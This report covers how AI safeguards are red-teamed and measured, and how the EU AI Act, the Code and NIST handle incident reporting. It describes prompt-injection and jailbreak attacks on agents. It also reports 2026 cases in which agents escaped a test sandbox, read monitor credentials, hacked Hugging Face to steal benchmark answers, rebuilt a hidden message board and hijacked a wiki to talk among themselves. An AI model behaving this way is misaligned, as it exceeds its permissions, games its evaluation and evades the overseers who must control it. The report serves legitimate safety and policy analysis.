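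An experiment from January 2025 shows how much the search for attacks matters. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, tested agents that ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection. While doing an ordinary task, each agent came across data containing a hidden instruction to do something harmful. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack in a public test suite succeeded 11% of the time.

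Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, so it worked beyond the examples used to design it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank.

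Both measurements used the same model but different attacks. Treating 11% as the model's vulnerability would have underestimated it by a factor of seven. The 81% figure doesn't show how vulnerable the models of late 2026 are, but newly designed attacks can produce a similar gap between measurements of later models.

Developers now try to allow for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from a test with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. Half of the fixed prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so they help show whether the model learned to resist attacks in general or only those in its training. In the adaptive test, when attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

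OpenAI also warns that its fixed prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. If testers keep only the prompts that broke last year's model, that model will refuse almost none of them, and almost any different model will look like an improvement. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers chose those prompts in a similar way, some of the difference comes from how they chose them.

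### What the metrics measure

Four measures are in common use, and a safeguard can do well on one of them and badly on another.

| Metric | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour | Depends on which attacks the testers chose |
| Success within k attempts | Chance that at least one of k attempts works | Depends on k and on what counts as one attempt |
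| Expert hours to a first universal jailbreak | Skilled work needed for a break that covers a whole class of requests | Varies with the expert, and gives only a minimum if nobody succeeds |
| Uplift | How much more a misuser can do with the model than without it | Slow to measure, and usually based on a substitute for the real harm |

#### Success rates and repeated attempts

Two agents with the same average attack success rate can pose very different risks. Suppose each is tested on two harmful tasks. Attacks on the first agent always work for one task and never for the other, while attacks on the second work at random half the time for both. Both agents have an attack success rate of 50% on a single attempt. After 25 attempts per task, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds is still 50% for the first agent but almost 100% for the second.

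CAISI's result fell between these extremes. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder for the attacker than others.

The tasks also differed in how harmful they were. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks aimed at the theft seldom worked, while attacks that made the agent download and run a malicious program often did. The average of 57% weights all the tasks equally. A company deciding whether to release such an agent would need the separate results, since a 5% chance of the ransom attack may matter more than a 95% chance of the harmless email.

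A chatbot can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests. If it refuses all of them, the rate is zero but the chatbot is useless. A success rate is therefore hard to judge without the rate at which the same safeguard blocks harmless requests. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype filter withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but blocked too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%, with similar robustness in automated tests.

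#### Hours of expert work

Universal jailbreaks have their own measure because many serious kinds of misuse take a long time. In its report on safeguards introduced in May 2025, Anthropic assumed that someone developing a weapon would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. If each of 50 answers needed a new jailbreak that took an hour to find, finding them all would take 50 hours, whereas a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find would work for all 50 answers.

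Hours of work are easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage is. A hobbyist might give up after an evening, but a criminal group could pay several people for a month. It is harder to know what to report when nobody succeeds. If a given kind of team finds universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent without finding one would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of less than about 25 hours per jailbreak. The result would still be consistent with an average of 30 hours or 30,000 hours.

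#### Uplift

To measure uplift, UK AISI had non-experts use advanced models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and compared them with a group that had only the internet. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7-fold increase is in the odds of success, so the change in the success rate depends on how many people succeed without a model. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying these by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54% with a model, which is 2.7 times as high. If 50% had succeeded, the rate with a model would be 82%, or about 1.6 times as high. A novice who can write a protocol may also still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

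If a new model is far more helpful to anyone who breaks its safeguards, the overall risk can rise even if a jailbreak takes twice as long to find.

### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards, so breaking the safeguards had not made the answers noticeably worse.

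However, the effort required had grown a great deal. UK AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later system's safeguards took more than seven hours to break, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

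This progress was uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and UK AISI often found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, gave jailbreaking times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A provider that reports only its best-defended subject could therefore give a very misleading picture of the whole model. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Models with downloadable weights were especially hard to protect, partly because the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer.

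A provider can't assume that its next model will resist attacks better just because it is more capable. UK AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so the benchmark scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

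Competitions add evidence from a larger and more varied group of attackers. Dziemian (2026), writing for the organiser, Gray Swan, reports a contest in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through indirect prompt injection. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. Participants averaged almost 600 attempts each, far more than most customers would make when checking a product themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. As with other red-teaming, the success rates don't estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong.

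#### Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

Tests of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that its cybersecurity safeguards were stronger than those UK AISI had broken in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, reports tests using tasks designed so that Anthropic's older models could usually complete them. If a tester failed to get Fable 5 to do a task, the reason was therefore probably the safeguards and not a lack of ability.

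In a public bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, participants made about 100,000 attempts and spent an estimated 1,000 hours working on Fable 5. SC Media reports that they found two jailbreaks that worked for a specific task and no universal ones. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic pointed out that most of these tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

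By September, 5.4% was no longer a suitable baseline because Anthropic had changed the automated test. For Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks, added seven and used a newer model to detect cheating, meaning passing the automatic check without really doing the task. It then reran the test on older models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. This was the right approach, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the score came from the model or the test. Cheating is a real concern, as UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own tests of cybersecurity capabilities.

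Results also depend on which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests in seven languages, without using jailbreaks and without the additional filters it uses in its products. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time when it had no standing instructions from Anthropic, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions used on Anthropic's website. The share of harmful responses was about 11 times as high without the instructions.

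#### GPT-6 Astra

Two tests can show a change in the same direction but of different sizes, as OpenAI's results for prompt injection do. In OpenAI's own automated test of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

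The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. Allowing 15 attempts explains part of the gap, because repeated attempts bring high and low rates closer together. But if OpenAI's rates applied independently to each of 15 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would still fall 14-fold, from 44% to 3%. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, then measured the result with tests based on GPT-Red. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside that process, so they are probably the better guide to what an outside attacker could do.

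### How far do red teams agree?

Two of the contractors who tested Fable 5.1 got different results on the same set of tasks. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks after more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs used more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and could not produce anything that someone could turn into a weapon. If Anthropic had hired only 10a Labs, it would not have heard about the 11 possible breaks.

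The testers and the developer also disagreed about how to classify the 11 cases. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that one was defensive work that its policy permits and that the other 10 consisted of requests that its policy allows individually. Six of those 10 cases produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of another, less capable model. The number of successful breaks was therefore 11, four or zero, depending on the definition.

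Anthropic's reading is reasonable if the question is whether Fable 5.1 alone will carry out an attack. But an attacker cares only whether the exploit works, and can use two models. Anthropic expects that less capable models would give comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. That is the right comparison, because the four cases matter much less if Anthropic is correct. Testers could check this by repeating the tasks with the weaker model alone.

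The overlap between teams' findings can also help to estimate how many weaknesses remain. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose team A finds 10 jailbreaks, team B finds eight, and four appear on both lists. Team A found half of team B's jailbreaks, so it may have found half of all that exist, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about six. If only one jailbreak were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 63 still unknown.

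This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method would still be more informative than one team's count, and it requires only that the teams work separately and let someone compare their lists.

### How well did tests before release predict later failures?

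Fable 5 is an unusually clear case because Anthropic predicted in its system card how well the cybersecurity filters would hold up. It did not expect them to be perfect, but expected them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI was still testing the final safeguards at the time and had developed a jailbreak within a few hours. The jailbreak worked only for single questions about offensive hacking, not for getting the model to carry out a whole attack, but it was an early sign that skilled testers could find gaps quickly.

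Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. By 12 June the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating a flaw. The government imposed export controls that day, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

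Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. It describes the bypass as minor and states that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. On this account, the tests predicted events fairly well. They had suggested that narrow jailbreaks were possible and universal ones very hard to find, and a narrow one appeared within three days.

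Finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about three days of that period. Anthropic restored access on 1 July and reported in September, after two more months of public use, that it still had no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the model. This differs from having found no universal jailbreak, because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that was very hard to discover might not count as critical.

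One launch can't show how well such tests predict failures in general. If a developer states before each of 20 launches that it is 90% confident nobody will find a universal jailbreak within three months, and someone finds one after eight of them, the developer is overconfident. The definition of a jailbreak and the observation period must stay the same across launches, so the change of wording between June and September would make such a record unreliable.

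After the June incident, Anthropic trained a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon's researchers reported. That figure measures resistance to one known attack. Like the 11% in CAISI's experiment, it doesn't show how well the filter will perform against an attack designed to defeat it.

### Is red-teaming too loosely defined to count as assurance?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of red-teaming as evidence of safety. It examined six exercises at AI companies and a public event, along with 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it, what access testers should have or what they should report. The term was used both for exercises in which experts worked for months and for ones in which members of the public had less than an hour for a task.

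These differences affected the results. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects could go untested. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six revealed problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much.

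They considered red-teaming necessary but perhaps not sufficient. In every exercise they studied, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before and after each exercise. Beforehand, for example, organisers should state which version of the model they will test, which safeguards are on and what level of risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they should report the time and money spent, and explain who will fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes.

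Practice has improved on several of these points. The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI give details that were often missing in 2024, such as hours worked, numbers of requests, limits on attempts and which safeguards were active. UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and an example of a safety case in May. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so a test result has to support a specific claim. The Code also sets requirements for testers' skills, access and independence.

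Testing is also less often a one-time event before launch. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one model.

Some of the criticism still applies. Developers mostly choose the contractors, the tasks and the amount of time, so 74 hours of testing may involve very different levels of skill at different companies. Evaluation methods also still have basic problems. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study on monitors, the software that tracks what a model does. In that study, the choice of attacks could make a monitor look more reliable than it was.

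There is also no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity in July 2026, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors.

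On this scale, a jailbreak's severity can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner finds it. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it also lets a developer lower a score by showing that other companies' models are just as helpful to attackers.

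A shared scale would have helped in June 2026, when the US government treated a bypass as grounds for export controls and Anthropic considered it minor. It would not have settled the matter alone, because someone has to judge how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, and the developer has a commercial interest in a low score. Feffer and colleagues similarly warned that in-house red teams may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while outside teams that would recommend it usually lack the power to block it.

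## What must happen when a safeguard fails after release?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code adds deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report and requires an analysis of what went wrong. The NIST Profile only recommends that organisations record incidents and learn from them. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it has led to one of the harms the law lists, so a provider doesn't have to report a failed safeguard as a serious incident if it hasn't led to such harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers the case.

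### Why robustness rules need incident handling

Red-teaming can't show that a safeguard will never fail, so providers should expect some failures in real use. The harm depends on how often a safeguard fails and how long the failure continues. Suppose attackers exploit a gap in a chatbot's filter 20 times a day. If the provider takes 60 days to find and close the gap, the attackers get 1,200 forbidden answers. A filter that failed half as often would reduce this to 600, whereas closing the original gap within two days would reduce it to 40.

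Quick correction doesn't help when a single answer can do enormous damage, or when the failure is in a downloaded copy of the model, which the provider can't repair. In those cases, nearly all the protection has to come from testing and safeguards before release.

### What the Profile recommends

Appendix A of the Profile defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. NIST wrote in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting such incidents. Public databases existed, but their operators decided case by case what to include, sometimes based on the amount of media coverage.

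NIST therefore concentrated on what organisations could do themselves. GV-4.3-002 recommends choosing a minimum set of fields for incident reports, such as the date, the system, a description, the impact and the people affected. MG-4.3-002 recommends tracking errors, negative impacts and near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. MG-4.3-001 recommends checking after an incident whether staff followed the response procedures and whether the procedures worked. MG-4.3-003 covers reporting to authorities, but only where a law already requires it, as US rules do for some self-driving car crashes.

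The suggested fields don't include which safeguard failed or how, and an organisation would need to know this to prevent a repeat. If it recorded only these fields, it would know that its chatbot had given someone dangerous advice, but not whether the filter had missed the answer or an engineer had switched the filter off.

### What the Act requires

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The report goes to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

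- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the Act defines a serious incident as harm that has already happened, although the rest of the law deals with the risk of future harm. It also notes that the definition refers to a malfunctioning system, but Article 55 applies to the provider of a model, which may not know what happens inside another company's product.

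The Act doesn't specify how many days "without undue delay" allows. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template follows the Code, which has the most detailed rules.

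### What the Code adds

#### Monitoring after release

A provider can report only what it knows, so Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring once a model is on the market. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists possible methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Providers that use the model in their own products must monitor it there too. They must also consider other sources, such as police reports and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to report problems.

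Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies. Evaluators who follow certain rules can publish their findings without legal or technical retaliation, and the provider can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This helps outsiders find failures that the provider missed or would prefer not to publicise.

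#### Deadlines and contents of reports

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. It is counted from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code's deadlines mostly match those for high-risk systems in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, but the Code adds a category for cybersecurity.

| What the incident led to | First report under the Code | Limit under Article 73 |
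|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

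Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. For example, a provider that learns on 1 March that its model took part in a cyberattack must report by 6 March. If it reports that day, the first update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. Measure 9.3 doesn't define "resolved", so a provider that can't fix the copies of a downloadable model that criminals are using might have to send updates indefinitely.

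The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. The root-cause analysis, which the provider can add later, must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". NIST's suggested fields do not include such an explanation of how the safeguard failed. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

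Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. The provider must consider them when it identifies risks, and its report on a serious incident must include any patterns among them that could reasonably be connected to that incident. The provider may also have to reconsider its Framework or update its Model Report because of a near miss. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only after the provider has decided that it undermines the case for the model's safety.

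These deadlines apply to companies that have signed the Code. Others must still report without undue delay, but they can argue about how much time that allows.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The company had been measuring how well the models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The environment had no direct internet access, but it included a program for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this program and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions and stole them from its production database.

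The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that monitored the agents.

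OpenAI had received warnings. An internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI once reset the board and fixed the flaws behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI accepted that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

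#### Who learned of the attack, and when

KQED reported that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause. OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contrasts this with the company's failure to report another incident, which came to light in September. OpenAI's 21 July announcement doesn't mention the report to the AI Office. The company has signed the Code and knew by 21 July that its models were involved, so if the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied, the report was due by 26 July at the latest.

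#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

One difficulty, as Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*, is that the attack arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Code also treats such breaches as serious, which makes it hard for a signatory to argue otherwise. A company that hasn't signed could still argue that a breach counts only if it leads to a harm on the Act's list.

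The other difficulty is that the attack happened during an internal test. Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55(1)(c) applies to models already on the market. OpenAI says the most capable model involved was a research prototype that it never intended to release. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but an unplanned escape is hard to describe as that kind of test.

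Three points count against this argument. The business association DIGITAL SME points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a released product available in Europe. Recital 115, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says that providers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, so the legislators seem to have meant to cover more than released products. The Commission also treats everything that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If the prototype came from the same run as a released model, its provider could have duties for both.

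Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta link to this article to support their doubts about the definition. Bastians and Herbosch seem to be right, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved as well as the prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

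#### What the AI Office did

The attack happened about three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI then supplied documents voluntarily, as did Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

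The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still considered it unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report.

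### Other incidents of 2026

Several other cases were harder to classify because the agents did less damage. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had reported this to the Commission. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The two accounts conflict unless they mean different kinds of report.

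In another case, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI called the agents' activity harmless and said it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

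Outside the EU, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed this almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

US state laws would not necessarily have produced earlier reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter usual limit of 72 hours. But all three states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met it.

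### Does a jailbreak without known harm count?

Under the Act, a working jailbreak becomes a reportable serious incident only when it leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm. This applies even to a universal jailbreak that produces accurate instructions for a weapon. The provider may never learn of the harm, since someone who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help is unlikely to tell the provider.

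The Code's treatment of near misses covers part of this gap. If police arrest a criminal who has obtained the instructions but not yet used them, a serious incident could clearly have happened. It is less clear whether a jailbreak that a paid tester finds and reports the same day is a near miss or a sign that monitoring works. In both cases, the provider must update its Model Report if the discovery materially undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. That is a better test than whether anyone has been hurt, but the provider is the first to apply it.

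### Is an agent's own misbehaviour a robustness failure?

OpenAI had deliberately weakened the refusals of the models that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody jailbroke them. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how well those refusals would have resisted an attacker. The agents were pursuing the goal of the test by means that OpenAI had not intended. Perturbation robustness doesn't describe this problem, because it concerns small changes to an input. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

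The safeguards around the models did fail, however. The test environment didn't contain the models, and staff didn't act on the alert in time. The Code's examples of mitigations include defences against the model itself, so by that standard the escape was a robustness failure, with the model as the attacker. NIST's broader definition, which includes limiting harm in unexpected settings, supports the same conclusion.

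Reporting shouldn't depend much on whether an incident came from an outside attack or from misbehaviour by the model. Hugging Face had to rebuild its security regardless of whether a criminal had instructed the agents. The Code's deadlines depend on the harm and the model's involvement, and its category for cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. The distinction belongs in the root-cause analysis, because the two causes need different repairs.

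### Should providers have to report more?

The main argument for wider reporting is that these incidents came to light through outside researchers or voluntary disclosure. Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover and the RubyGems activity. Küsters observes that everything the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from two companies that chose to disclose it. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. The test-flight comparison is apt because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents from those tests.

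Earlier warnings could also help. If OpenAI had been required to report the escapes it noticed in May and June, the AI Office would have known about the problem before the attack in July. The Office might have done nothing, since it did not yet have its enforcement powers. But writing a report would at least have forced someone at OpenAI to explain why the evaluation should continue.

A wider reporting duty would create more work for both providers and the AI Office. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. If providers reported 7,200 jailbreaks a year, each person would have 200 to assess on top of their other work, and an important report could easily go unread. Small providers would find the paperwork hardest. Under the Code, they may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but their models can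 still do serious damage.

Confidentiality is another concern, because a detailed report of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers if it leaked and may contain commercial secrets. The Act protects confidential information that providers send to the AI Office, so confidentiality is a stronger objection to immediate publication than to private reporting. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a legal duty to publish records of what engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would give outsiders much better evidence, but some details would have to wait until the affected companies had repaired their systems.

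Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal notes that the Commission takes the same position. Companies still have an incentive not to look for problems, since one that monitors its models badly will have less to report. The AI Office has therefore opened other ways to learn about problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

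A narrower extension would avoid most of these drawbacks. The EU could require providers to report promptly whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if the model is not on the market and no one can show serious harm. This rule would have covered the attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's model entered, without requiring a report for every successful jailbreak. Providers could send the AI Office periodic summaries of jailbreaks and other near misses, with a separate report for any universal jailbreak that undermines their case for releasing the model.

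## What must providers write down about their mitigations, and who checks it?

Under the Code, a provider must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, which safety mitigations it relies on and where those mitigations fall short. The Act alone requires less detail, and a provider hands over its records only when an authority requests them. The European Commission checks compliance, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. The NIST Profile recommends several kinds of records, but no US agency collects them or checks compliance. However, Texas law gives companies that follow the Profile a possible defence in court.

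### Records under the three documents

| | The Profile | The Act (Annex XI, section 2) | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Instructions to red-teamers and a history of testing | Evaluation strategies and results, and how the provider tests under attack | Methods, results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Safety mitigations | Mostly left to the organisation | Adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning | Every mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations |
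| Uncertainty | Risks that nobody could measure, and why | How the provider looks for limitations | Assumptions, safety margins and conditions that would undermine the case for release |
| Retention | The organisation decides | No period stated | At least 10 years from the model's release |
| Recipient | None | AI Office and national authorities, on request | AI Office, normally by the day of release |

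MS-1.1-009 and MS-2.8-002 are among the Profile's most important actions for robustness. MS-1.1-009 recommends recording which risks an organisation can't measure and why, for example because it lacks money or a suitable method. MS-2.8-002 covers the instructions given to red-teamers. A reader needs these to interpret a test that found no problems, since testers who were told to look for offensive jokes probably didn't try to get instructions for a weapon.

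GV-1.5-003 recommends a policy for keeping the history of tests, but doesn't specify for how many years. If a chatbot resists a certain jailbreak in March but fails against it in September, engineers need the March results to know that something changed in between. They can then check each update since March.

Annex XI of the Act requires providers to describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria and metrics. Where applicable, they must also describe their arrangements for adversarial testing, any adaptations of the model, and how the system's software components fit together. Providers don't have to argue that the results are good enough. Under the Code, signatories cover these duties through Measure 10.1, as the European Commission explains in the Code's transparency chapter.

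### What goes into a Model Report

Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the provider to include in its Model Report a detailed justification, with safety margins, of why it considers the risks acceptable. The provider must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

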